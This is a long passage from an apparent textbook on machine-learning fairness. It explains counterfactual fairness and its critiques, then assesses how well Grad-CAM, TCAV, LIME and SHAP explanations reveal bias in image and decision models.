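Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels at which an analyst can build a counterfactually fair predictor, each requiring stronger assumptions than the last. At level 1, the analyst uses only observable features that the protected characteristic does not affect, directly or indirectly. There are usually few of these, and identifying them requires knowing the rough causal order of the variables, but no equations. At level 2, the analyst postulates a hidden variable that influences the observable features with some randomness, and infers its value for each person. At level 3, the analyst models every observable feature as a fixed function of its causes plus an error term, and uses the error terms as inputs to the predictor.

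Kusner and colleagues tried this with a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from earlier grades and law school entrance exam scores, treating race and sex as protected characteristics. They believed that race and sex affect both earlier grades and exam scores, which ruled out level 1. For level 2, they assumed a hidden variable called knowledge. For level 3, they predicted each student's earlier grades and exam score from race and sex alone, and kept only the differences between the actual values and these predictions. If a student's earlier grades were 0.2 points higher than predicted, the final model would use +0.2 in place of those grades.

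| Predictor | What it uses | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Earlier grades, exam score, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Earlier grades and exam score | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | Differences from what race and sex predict | 0.918 |

The two fair predictors had errors 5% to 6% larger than the full model's. The level 3 predictor was the more accurate of the two because its stronger assumptions let it extract more information from the data.

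To find out how unfair the other two predictors were, the researchers assumed their level 2 model was true. They used it to simulate students with a different race or sex and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, to a lesser extent, those of the model that omits race and sex. Changing sex made little difference to either, because sex had hardly any effect on grades or exam scores in the fitted equations.

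Unawareness reduced the unfairness here but did not remove it. Adding race increased it, unlike in the red car case, because the assumed equations let race affect first-year grades themselves. These results all depend on the level 2 model. The study shows how the method works and how much accuracy it loses, but it is weak evidence about what would have happened to these students had they been of another race.

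### Equations that no data can test

Kusner and colleagues concede that structural equations are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. Silva gives an example that also applies to the red car. The insurer assumed that a driver would be equally aggressive in either group. Perhaps each driver would instead have one level of aggressiveness in group 0, $U_0$, and another in group 1, $U_1$, so that $X = A + U_A$ and $Y = 2U_A$. Let $U_0$ and $U_1$ be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$.

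Each person is observed in only one group, so the data look the same whatever $\rho$ is. Even an experiment that could somehow assign people to groups would not reveal it. But whether the model $2X - 2A$ is counterfactually fair depends on $\rho$. For the driver in the table, $U_0 = 0.5$, and his $U_1$ has mean $0.5\rho$ and variance $1-\rho^2$. The model predicts 1 for him in his actual group. If $\rho = 1$, it also predicts 1 for him in the other group. If $\rho = 0.8$, its prediction for him in the other group has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2, so the model fails the definition.

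If $\rho$ is less than 1 in this example, a score that an insurer calculates from $A$ and $X$ can be fair only if it is the same for everybody. The driver's preference for red could have taken any value had he belonged to the other group, so his score would have to match the scores of everyone in that group. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for college admissions. Under one prominent causal definition of fairness, the college has to admit all applicants with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

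They also show that causal fairness rules almost always lead to policies that are worse for everyone who values both academic preparation and diversity, because a college that ignored the rules could do better on both. Silva responds to this kind of worry by arguing that counterfactual fairness constrains predictions, and that an institution can still consider other aims, such as a minimum intake from some background, when it turns predictions into decisions. This lets the institution pursue diversity, but it does not help if the only fair prediction is the same for everyone.

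An auditor cannot avoid these assumptions but can check how much the result depends on them. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes a suitable measure, the share of decisions that would switch. If a lender refused 55 people and would have approved 11 of them had they belonged to the other group, the positive switch rate is 20%. The auditor can calculate this rate under several plausible causal models. A rate that stays high under all of them is much better evidence than a high rate under one.

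Other approaches use no causal model. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), which studies credit decisions, instead matches people with their nearest neighbours on merit. But this again requires choosing a metric for how similar two people are.

### Is it just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal modeling in counterfactual fairness achieves little more than closing the gap in outcomes between groups. They try to prove this in both directions, from counterfactual fairness to demographic parity and from demographic parity to counterfactual fairness.

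Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if the background variables are independent of group, so that talent, for instance, has the same distribution in both groups. A counterfactually fair prediction depends on a person's background variables but not on their group, so the average prediction must be the same for both groups.

Any predictor that satisfies demographic parity can be converted into one that counts as counterfactually fair, by defining its output as the background variable $U$ and having a new predictor return $U$. In this causal model the group does not affect $U$, so changing the group does not change the new predictor's output.

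Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in simple causal models, but rejects the argument that parity implies counterfactual fairness, because labelling a number $U$ does not make it a cause of someone's behaviour. The insurance model $2X - 2A$ is a counterexample, since it satisfies demographic parity for every value of $\rho$ but is counterfactually fair only if $\rho = 1$.

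Rosenblatt and Witter assume that the analyst has only a predictor and can choose any causal model. Their proof works under that assumption, but an auditor could not let a lender choose the model so freely. The lender could defend any score that shows no outcome gap between groups by declaring that the score was the applicants' true merit. Similarly, a network can pass a similarity test if the test's metric comes from the network's own last layer.

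*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) assumes a hidden ability that is independent of group and can be worked out from a person's features and group. Counterfactual fairness then means demographic parity among people of the same ability. For example, suppose that half of the applicants from each group have high ability. A college admits 80% of the high-ability applicants and 40% of the others from group *a*, but 40% of the high-ability applicants and 80% of the others from group *b*. It admits 60% of each group, which satisfies overall demographic parity, but it violates counterfactual fairness because applicants of the same ability are twice as likely to be admitted from one group as from the other.

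If the background variables are independent of group, an auditor can prove that a system is counterfactually unfair by finding a genuine outcome gap, without looking inside the system. All three of the lender's models from the first section would fail, including the one that uses only income, because under this assumption incomes could differ between the groups only if group membership affected income. The absence of a gap is much weaker evidence that a system is counterfactually fair.

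### People who never reach the data

The assumption of independence is often wrong. In the United States and many other countries, a child's race at birth is correlated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, therefore do not defend the assumption for race, even in the general population. They find it more plausible for sex, because a baby's sex is close to random. Even for sex, the assumption can fail in a dataset, because the people in it are rarely a random sample.

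In the law school study, the usual assumptions imply that if the male applicants had been born female, they would have had the same characteristics, as a group, as the female applicants. But some of them might never have applied. In the 1950s, for example, most men at college would probably not have gone had they been women, so they would have had no college grades for a model to predict.

Fawkes and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem in some datasets and applied it to Adult, a popular collection of 48,842 records from the 1994 US census database. Adult includes only people who meet certain conditions, such as working some hours and earning more than $100 a year. A woman in the general population was about 0.48 times as likely as a man to qualify. If the usual assumptions held within the dataset, this ratio would apply to every kind of woman, so no woman's chance of inclusion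 could exceed 0.48. But any woman in the census who met the conditions was certain to be included. So no causal model of the usual kind can give the right counterfactuals for sex in Adult, even though researchers have used the dataset to demonstrate causal fairness methods.

Selection can also make a supposedly fair prediction seem unfair. Fawkes and colleagues imagine a disability that halves the time a student can study. A student who applies to law school despite it is probably exceptional, but a model built from applicants' data would treat a typical disabled applicant like an average applicant without the disability.

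Silva answers by comparing two candidates with the same score. To illustrate with numbers, suppose both scored 70. The disabled candidate would have scored 85 without her disability, and the other would have scored 55 with it. A predictor that averages each candidate's two scores is counterfactually fair and gives them 77.5 and 62.5, so the disabled candidate gets credit for her achievement. This works if the model has the correct counterfactual scores. But if only exceptional disabled students apply, disabled and non-disabled applicants might have the same average score. A model fitted to applicants alone could then imply that the disability has no effect on scores, and the predictor would make no adjustment. Silva agrees that selection is an important problem, but he shows only that the definition can handle the case, not that an analyst with only the applicants' data could.

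### Whether race can be a cause

All of these calculations assume that it makes sense to imagine the same person with a different race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects this assumption in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, wears white make-up to find out how New York treats white men.

She objects to such experiments in principle because they reduce race to its signs, such as skin colour or a name. She takes the constructivist view that institutions such as slavery, segregation and immigration law created racial categories, and that these categories shape what a person's other traits mean to people. Wearing a hoodie, for example, can have fatal consequences because of race. If so, we cannot even imagine two people who differ only in race. She concludes that recognising discrimination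 requires an account of what the categories are and a moral theory of fair treatment, and that measuring an effect of race cannot replace these. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) makes a similar case about sex, and argues that causal graphs rest on a mistaken theory of what sex is.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, consider Nora, a Latina whose application failed. To say whether she would have succeeded had she not been Latina, we need to decide what being Latina consists of and which imaginary world is most like ours. Different choices can lead to different answers. They suspect that the only theory of race that lets us simply switch a person's race is the biological one, which they regard as scientifically outdated.

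Kusner and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. Randomising the names on job applications, for instance, changes the race an employer perceives. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed perception of race either. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe that most research on causal effects defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race and often equates it with disparate treatment, so such studies could establish or discredit claims in court.

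*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) accepts that race is a social construction but still treats it as a cause, comparing it to colour. A bird that has learned to peck at red things will peck at a crimson object. Changing the object from red to blue would also change its exact shade, but the bird still pecks because the object is red. Similarly, race may be a high-level description of many specific facts, so that changing it means changing some of them. The analyst has to list the facts that count as part of race, and others can challenge the list.

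This seems to be the best available reply, though it shifts the disagreement to what race is. The lender that approves people by postcode is treating them differently by race if living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of what race is, but is using a proxy if it is only an effect of race.

The dispute is also a bigger problem for counterfactual fairness than for simpler tests. An auditor can change the name on a form and see what a model does without a theory of race, but needs one to calculate what the applicant's income and address would have been had the applicant belonged to another racial group.

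### Fair and unfair routes

Counterfactual fairness in its basic form treats every effect of group membership as unfair. The usual counterexample is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university rejected women more often than men, largely because women more often applied to departments that rejected most of their applicants.

In a hypothetical university, one department admits 60% of applicants and the other admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 80% of men apply to the first and 80% of women to the second, the university admits 52% of men and 28% of women. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that in a model of this case, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if there are no hidden common causes. The 24-point gap would therefore count as unfair, although neither department treats men and women differently.

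Path-specific versions of the definition treat some causal routes from group to decision as fair and others as unfair. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the protected characteristic been different only along the unfair routes. In the Berkeley admissions example, an effect of sex through the applicant's choice of department would be fair, but a direct effect of sex on admission would not.

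Nilforoshan and colleagues show how to calculate this for a college that sees only an applicant's race and test score. In their causal model, race affects educational opportunities. Opportunities affect how well prepared a student is, and preparation raises the test score. Opportunities also affect the score directly, for example through coaching for the test. A college might accept the route through preparation but not the one through coaching. To test the coaching route, we recalculate the test score with the opportunities the applicant would have had in the other group, $E(a')$, but with her actual preparation $M$:

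$$\bar{T} = f_T(E(a'), M)$$

We then give the college this new score and her actual race. If her chance of admission changes, coaching has an unfair effect on the decision.

Chiappa and Gillam correct predictions for such effects. As an example with linear equations, suppose a university adds up points for a school test and for coursework. Members of one group lose 2 points directly because of biased assessors. They also score 4 points lower on the test because of worse schools. Each test point adds 1 to the total and another 0.5 through coursework, because schools use the test to decide who takes advanced classes. Finally, members of the group lose 3 points because they tend to choose different subjects, which the university considers fair. The unfair effect is

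$$-2 + (-4)(1 + 0.5) = -8$$

so the correction adds 8 points to the total of each member of the group and leaves the 3-point loss alone. Each applicant's own test result still counts, whereas some earlier methods averaged over it or cancelled it out.

Someone still has to decide which routes are fair. Kusner and colleagues accept the effect of department choice at Berkeley because they regard the choice as under the applicant's control, whatever cultural pressures influenced it. A critic could reply that those pressures make the route unfair. The lender's income model raises the same question, since whether it passes depends on whether the route through income is fair.

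Path-specific methods also face the difficulties described earlier. Fawkes and colleagues point out that separating the effects along different routes generally requires background variables to be independent, and selection can make them dependent. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) objects that these methods still switch race between white and Black within a causal diagram, as the original definition does. Tracing more routes does not answer Kohler-Hausmann's objection to this switch. But it makes the disagreement more specific, because a lender defending its model has to say which effects of race it considers acceptable, and an applicant can dispute them one at a time.

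## Heatmaps and concept scores for image classifiers

An image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories, receives only the colours of pixels. Unlike a lender's model, it has no named inputs, such as postcode or income, that someone disputing a decision could ask about, and nobody can remove sex from a photograph of a face by deleting a single input. To find out what such a model relies on, researchers trace its output back to regions of the picture or to concepts that people can name. Two popular tools are Grad-CAM, which draws heatmaps, and TCAV, which scores concepts.

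### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed *Grad-CAM* for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter responds to a pattern, such as an edge in the early layers or part of an object in the later ones. It produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that records how strongly the pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM normally uses the last of these layers, where the patterns are complex but the grids still preserve location. In two of the paper's networks, the grid is 14 by 14.

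Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $y^c$ for the network's score for a class $c$, such as "nurse". The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the score with respect to every value in every feature map, which is how fast the score would rise if that value rose slightly.
2. Average the gradients over the $Z$ positions in each map, which gives the map a weight: $$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$
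3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
4. Replace negative values with zero, stretch the grid to the size of the image and colour it.

In symbols, the heatmap is

$$L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose one filter responds to long hair and has a weight of 3 for "nurse", and another responds to stethoscopes and has a weight of −2. The two filters have values of 0.8 and 0.1 over a woman's hair, so the weighted sum there is 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 2.2. They have values of 0 and 0.9 over the stethoscope on her chest, so the sum there is −1.8, which the method sets to 0. The heatmap colours her hair and leaves the stethoscope blank, although the stethoscope lowered her "nurse" score considerably.

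Removing the negative values makes the heatmaps better at locating objects, but it hides evidence against a class. If a woman's face lowers her "doctor" score, the heatmap for "doctor" will not show it. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients to show this evidence. Someone looking for discrimination needs both versions, because a complaint is usually about what counted against a person.

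The heatmap is also only an approximation. A more direct but slower method covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how the score changes. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM's rank correlation with this method was 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement. The older methods in the comparison had correlations between 0.168 and 0.220.

### How TCAV scores a concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The investigator chooses the concept to test. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of whether "woman" matters to a model's output for "doctor".

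The investigator collects pictures of women and a set of comparison pictures, runs them all through the network and records the activations in one layer. A simple linear classifier then finds the boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The concept direction, $v$, is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the pictures of women. For each picture $x$ of a doctor, with activations $h(x)$, the investigator calculates how the "doctor" score would change after a small step in that direction:

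$$S(x) = \nabla y^c(h(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of the doctor pictures $X_c$ for which this number is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}$$

If the "doctor" score would rise for 60 of 100 pictures, the TCAV score is 60%. Investigators repeat the procedure with random sets of pictures to check that a meaningless direction would not score as highly.

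Unlike a heatmap, TCAV can handle a concept that has no particular location in the picture. But the TCAV score is only the share of pictures in which a step towards the concept raises the class score, however slightly. If a step towards "woman" raised the "doctor" score by a negligible amount in every picture, the TCAV score would be 100%, even if no decision changed.

### The doctor and nurse classifier

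The claim that heatmaps expose bias goes back to an experiment in the Grad-CAM paper. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but got only 82% right on a separate test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network was mistaking several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy rose to 90%, and in the published examples the heatmaps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

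Images from the search engine did not reveal the problem because a rule that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for about 86% of the training images. The same rule would be right half the time on pictures with equal numbers of men and women in each job.

The heatmaps showed a difference that a count of errors would have missed. Both networks recognised one of the nurses correctly, but the first relied on the nurse's face and the second on the sleeves. Still, the experiment is a weak test of whether heatmaps can detect bias. The paper shows examples but does not count how many heatmaps highlighted faces before and after the correction. The researchers also had the pattern of errors and the make-up of the training data, either of which would have suggested a sex bias without a heatmap.

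### A test with known amounts of bias

Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, tested the claim on networks they had deliberately biased. They collected 1,600 pictures of doctors and nurses, balanced by sex and skin colour, and used them to train five versions of AlexNet, an older image network. The first version's training set had only male doctors and female nurses, the last had only female doctors and male nurses, and the other three fell in between.

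The first network recognised 81.0% of male doctors but 62.8% of female doctors, and 77.5% of female nurses but 57.0% of male nurses. However, on test images with the same imbalance as its training images, it scored 79.3%, slightly more than the balanced network's 77.8%, so a developer who tested only on such images would have preferred the biased network.

Tong and Kagal then examined 200 heatmaps from each network. They counted a heatmap as biased-looking if it highlighted the face, head or hair, or headwear that only one sex tends to wear, such as a hijab but not a surgical cap.

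| Men to women among the training doctors | Accuracy gap between the sexes (points) | Heatmaps that looked biased | Difference between TCAV scores for "man" and "woman" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 19.4 | 19% | 44.0 |
| 3 to 1 | 3.7 | 20% | 37.5 |
| 1 to 1 | 2.0 | 16% | 6.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 9.2 | 18% | 32.5 |
| All women | 25.9 | 19% | 34.5 |

The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women within each job, averaged over the two jobs. For the balanced network, the published accuracies of the four groups imply a gap of 4.0 rather than 2.0, but this hardly affects the comparison.

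The share of heatmaps that looked biased was almost the same for every network. With 200 heatmaps each, even the difference between 16% and 20% could easily be due to chance. Someone who found that 19% of a network's heatmaps fell on faces could not tell whether its accuracy gap was 2 points or 26.

The mistakes were more informative. When the first network's heatmaps fell on a doctor's face or hair, the network was wrong in 7 of 8 cases for women and 3 of 10 for men. A measure based on such differences was 10.8 for the balanced network, and 59.6 and 39.3 for the two extreme ones. But calculating it requires labels for the sex and job of the people pictured, and anyone with those labels can compute the accuracy gap directly.

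TCAV separated the balanced network from the other four but did not measure how biased those four were. The difference between its scores was larger for the network with a gap of 3.7 points than for the one with a gap of 25.9. Tong and Kagal write that the scores follow the expected trend, which is true for doctors, but the published scores for nurses show the opposite. In the network whose training images showed only female nurses, the nurse score was 98% for "man" and 56% for "woman". In the balanced network, both concepts scored above 80% for both jobs, which could not happen if "man" and "woman" were exactly opposite directions.

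The directions probably captured more than sex. Most of the people in the concept pictures were white, which raised the scores for volleyball in a parallel experiment with basketball and volleyball players.

The study's design may make heatmaps look worse than they are. The researchers kept the convolutional layers fixed and retrained only the layers after them, so all five networks produced identical feature maps and differed only in how they weighted them. Heatmaps might change more when developers retrain every layer. The study shows that a count of suspicious heatmaps can miss a large accuracy gap, but not that it always will.

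### What a heatmap on a face leaves open

When Grad-CAM highlights a person's head, it cannot show whether the network used information about sex, age, skin colour, expression or a surgical cap, because it adds the feature maps together. Suppose one filter responds to beards and another to smiles, and both have a value of 1 around a bearded man's smile. A network that gives the beard filter a weight of 2 and the smile filter a weight of 0 produces the same heatmap as a network that does the reverse. The heatmap's grid is also coarse. On an image 224 pixels wide, each of the 14 columns covers 16 pixels, so a face in a full-length photograph may occupy only a few squares.

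Tong and Kagal give an example of two networks that both favoured male doctors. Their heatmaps both highlighted the face of the same male nurse, but only one network classified him correctly. To learn whether sex made the difference, an investigator would have to change the signs of sex, for instance by editing the image, and keep the expression and clothing the same.

People's own suspicions about bias also affect how they read a heatmap. Tong and Kagal trained one network on pictures in which basketball players tended to be men and to wear red. Most of its heatmaps highlighted the jersey and shorts, which made the effect of sex hard to estimate. They point out that most people would see nothing wrong with a heatmap that highlights a jersey but would call one that highlights a face biased.

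Sometimes a heatmap has nothing to highlight. Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, studied a network that answers 40 yes-or-no questions about faces, such as whether a person has bushy eyebrows. It learned from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. When one answer was much more common than the other in the training data, the heatmaps for the common answer often fell on the corners of the picture or were empty. The network calculates its score as

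$$z = w\cdot\varphi + b$$

where $\varphi$ is a list of features from the image, $w$ contains their weights, and $b$ is a constant. For a rare attribute the constant alone can produce a "no". Zhang and colleagues believe that the corners, which contain no useful information, act as a second constant.

They then trained a network that gave more weight to the rarer answers. For heavy make-up, which appears in 38% of the pictures, the share of the heat in the expected region for a "no" rose from 24% to 59%. A network that refuses people by default could likewise produce empty heatmaps for the people it refuses, whether or not it treats them fairly.

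### Predicting race from X-rays

Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, which radiologists cannot do. The study was later published in a journal as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). It reports the AUC, which for Black patients is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUC for Black patients was between 0.97 and 0.99, and it was still at least 0.96 when a network trained on one collection was tested on another.

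The obvious explanations did not account for this. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Dimming the brightest parts of the images, which removes information about bone density, left the AUC at 0.94 or higher.

The researchers made Grad-CAM heatmaps for random cases and showed them to five radiologists, who found no consistent anatomical pattern. Other tests explained why:

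- Covering the regions that the heatmaps highlighted reduced the AUC for Black patients from 0.94 to 0.79, so these regions mattered but much of the information lay elsewhere.
- The researchers divided each image into nine squares. Removing any one of them left the AUC for white patients at 0.90 or 0.91, and a single square on its own gave between 0.60 and 0.88.
- Networks still performed well on images that a filter had stripped of everything except fine detail, although radiologists could no longer tell that these were X-rays.

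The networks' only task was to predict race, so they must have used information about it, yet experts found nothing in the heatmaps. Equally unremarkable heatmaps from a network that diagnoses disease are therefore no evidence that it ignores race. The issue affects many products, since the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 671 AI devices for radiology by May 2024, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

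Banerjee and colleagues also predicted race from the activations of a network trained to detect disease, with an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. They thought such networks were likely to use race in their diagnoses. But a network can encode race without using it, so *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) examines whether their conclusion follows.

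Later studies point to how hospitals take and process the images. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, found that race was predictable from the number of pixels of each shade of grey. These counts contain no locations, so a heatmap could not show this cue as a place in the body.

Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traces part of the effect to technical factors in how hospitals take X-rays. Correcting for these factors reduced underdiagnosis bias. A network underdiagnoses when it classifies a sick patient as healthy, and *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* points out that this can leave the patient untreated.

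*RadDiff* (2026) uses a system that describes in words how two sets of images differ. The paper trained a network to predict race from 15,000 chest X-rays, and selected images of white and Asian patients on which the network was more than 95% confident. The paper concluded that the network relied largely on cues from image acquisition and context rather than anatomy. However, describing how two sets differ does not prove that the network used those differences. Lotter's evidence is stronger because correcting for the technical factors changed the diagnoses.

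Banerjee and colleagues had considered technical factors and thought them insufficient. In two of their datasets, patients of every race had gone through the same procedures in the same places, and the networks also worked across hospitals. Such factors may therefore be only part of the explanation.

### Comparing one heatmap with another

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, replace human judgement with a calculation. They compare a network's heatmap for one attribute, such as wearing lipstick, with its heatmap for sex on the same picture. If $\hat M_1$ and $\hat M_2$ are the two heatmaps, each scaled so that its values sum to 1, their overlap is

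$$B = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \hat M_{1,ij}\,\hat M_{2,ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \left(\frac{\hat M_{1,ij}+\hat M_{2,ij}}{2}\right)^2}$$

Identical heatmaps score 1 and heatmaps with nothing in common score 0. Scores in between can look high. For example, two heatmaps that each cover two squares evenly and share one of them score 0.25/0.375 = 0.67.

The measure worked well on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The researchers increased the share of training birds that appeared on their usual background from 50% to 100%. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background fell from 81% to 21%, and the overlap between the heatmaps and the outline of the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42. The heatmaps reflected the bias here, unlike in Tong and Kagal's experiment, probably because a bird and its background occupy different parts of the picture. In a photograph of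 a person, the visual cues to the person's sex often overlap with the features that the network should use.

The results for CelebA illustrate this problem. The heatmap for lipstick had an overlap of 0.94 with the heatmap for sex, the highest of any attribute, and it covered the eyes, nose and hair as well as the mouth. This is a good reason to suspect the networks used sex to guess whether someone was wearing lipstick. But the heatmap for eyeglasses also overlapped heavily with the one for sex, at 0.86, although glasses and sex were only weakly correlated.

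Serianni and colleagues trained separate networks to predict sex from pictures with and without glasses. When everyone in the pictures wore glasses, the heatmap for sex moved to the mouth. They concluded that the predictions of glasses and sex had depended on different features in the same region, so the high overlap had been a false alarm.

They also compared blond hair with wavy hair, which had similar correlations with sex. The overlaps with the heatmap for sex were 0.72 for blond hair and 0.65 for wavy hair. When the researchers varied how strongly each attribute was correlated with sex in the training data, the overlap for wavy hair followed the correlation closely, but the overlap for blond hair did not change. They suspect that an unlabelled feature connects blond hair with sex in these photographs, in which case balancing the labels would not remove the bias. An accuracy table would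 not have suggested this, but discovering it required retraining the network many times, which an outside auditor usually cannot do.

### Heatmaps before and after a correction

If heatmaps reflect unfairness, they should change when someone makes a network fairer. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise smiles in CelebA, using pictures chosen so that smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie (*Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal Using Saliency Maps*). Stefanowski (2026) reports that such networks consistently misclassified people in neckties as not smiling (*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*).

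The researchers drew a rectangle around the necktie area and measured how much of the heat fell inside it. They also compared how often the network detected real smiles, and how often it reported smiles that were not there, in people with and without neckties. They used the larger of the two gaps to measure violations of equalised odds. Methods that suppress the necktie's concept direction moved heat out of the rectangle and reduced the violations, although they are not designed to enforce equalised odds. A method that trained the network directly for fairness also moved heat out of the rectangle. The researchers conclude that reducing either the heat on the necktie or the unfairness also reduces the other.

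Their results include an exception, a method that changed only the threshold for turning a score into a decision. It left every heatmap unchanged because a heatmap explains the score, which is computed before the threshold is applied. Two systems can therefore have identical heatmaps and very different gaps in outcomes between groups.

The experiment also used an easy case, treating wearing a necktie as the protected attribute, when in practice a necktie is a proxy for sex. A necktie occupies its own region of the image, well away from the mouth, whereas a person's sex can't be marked off with a rectangle.

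In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) used heatmaps to correct a network that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,830 photographs, half of men and half of women. The network was 74.6% accurate, and about three-quarters of the heat in its heatmaps fell on the background. One of their methods adds copies of training photographs with altered backgrounds, so that the background becomes less useful for guessing sex. Another penalises the network during training for being sensitive to background pixels.

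The most successful version raised the overlap between the heatmaps and the outline of the person from 0.32 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The share of errors that concerned women fell from 53.8% to 52.0%, which the researchers present as an improvement in fairness. But accuracy fell to 66.1%, and the network made more errors about both sexes. For every 1,000 test pictures, errors about women rose from roughly 137 to 176 and errors about men from roughly 117 to 163.

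Across all the versions they tried, better heatmaps did not reliably come with errors split more evenly between men and women. The version whose heatmaps matched the outline of the person least had the most even split, with 51.3% of errors about men and 48.7% about women. The outlines also included clothing, so a network that judged people entirely by stereotypical clothes could have scored well for relying on the right part of the picture.

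## Feature scores and proxies in decisions about people

Models for credit, hiring and bail usually take named facts as input, such as income, years of experience or previous arrests, so an explanation can give each fact its own score. The two best-known methods for calculating these scores, LIME and SHAP, require only many runs of the model and some data on typical people.

### How LIME and SHAP work

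*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which uses a simple formula to approximate a complicated model for cases similar to one person's. To explain a refused loan, LIME makes many altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of a few features to the model's outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The coefficients of that sum are the feature scores.

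LIME can expose a classifier's reliance on a cue that nobody intended it to use. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME's scores showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

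However, the scores describe the model only for inputs close to one person's. The lender's income model from the first section approves everyone who earns more than 30,000. For an applicant who earns 60,000, small changes in income never change the decision. If LIME tried only small changes, it would give income a score of zero, even though income is the only feature the model uses.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. SHAP divides the gap between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction. Write $v(S)$ for the expected prediction when we know only the person's features in the set $S$. With $M$ features in all, the score of feature $i$ is

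$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

If a person's features are revealed one at a time, the expected prediction can change with each one. The score for feature $i$ is the change when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. The scores add up exactly to the gap between the person's prediction and the expected prediction before any features are revealed. Lundberg and Lee prove that, within a broad class of methods, only this one combines that property with two other desirable ones.

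Calculating $v(S)$ requires filling in the features that we pretend not to know. The usual shortcut is to vary features independently, which means taking the missing values from other people's records without regard to the values already revealed. In a linear model, revealing a feature then changes the expected prediction by the same amount in every order, so the score is simply

$$\phi = w(x - \bar{x})$$

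where $w$ is the feature's weight in the model, $x$ is the person's value and $\bar{x}$ is the average value. If a model adds 2 points for every thousand of income, an applicant who earns 10,000 less than average gets an income score of −20.

### Race scores for the red car models

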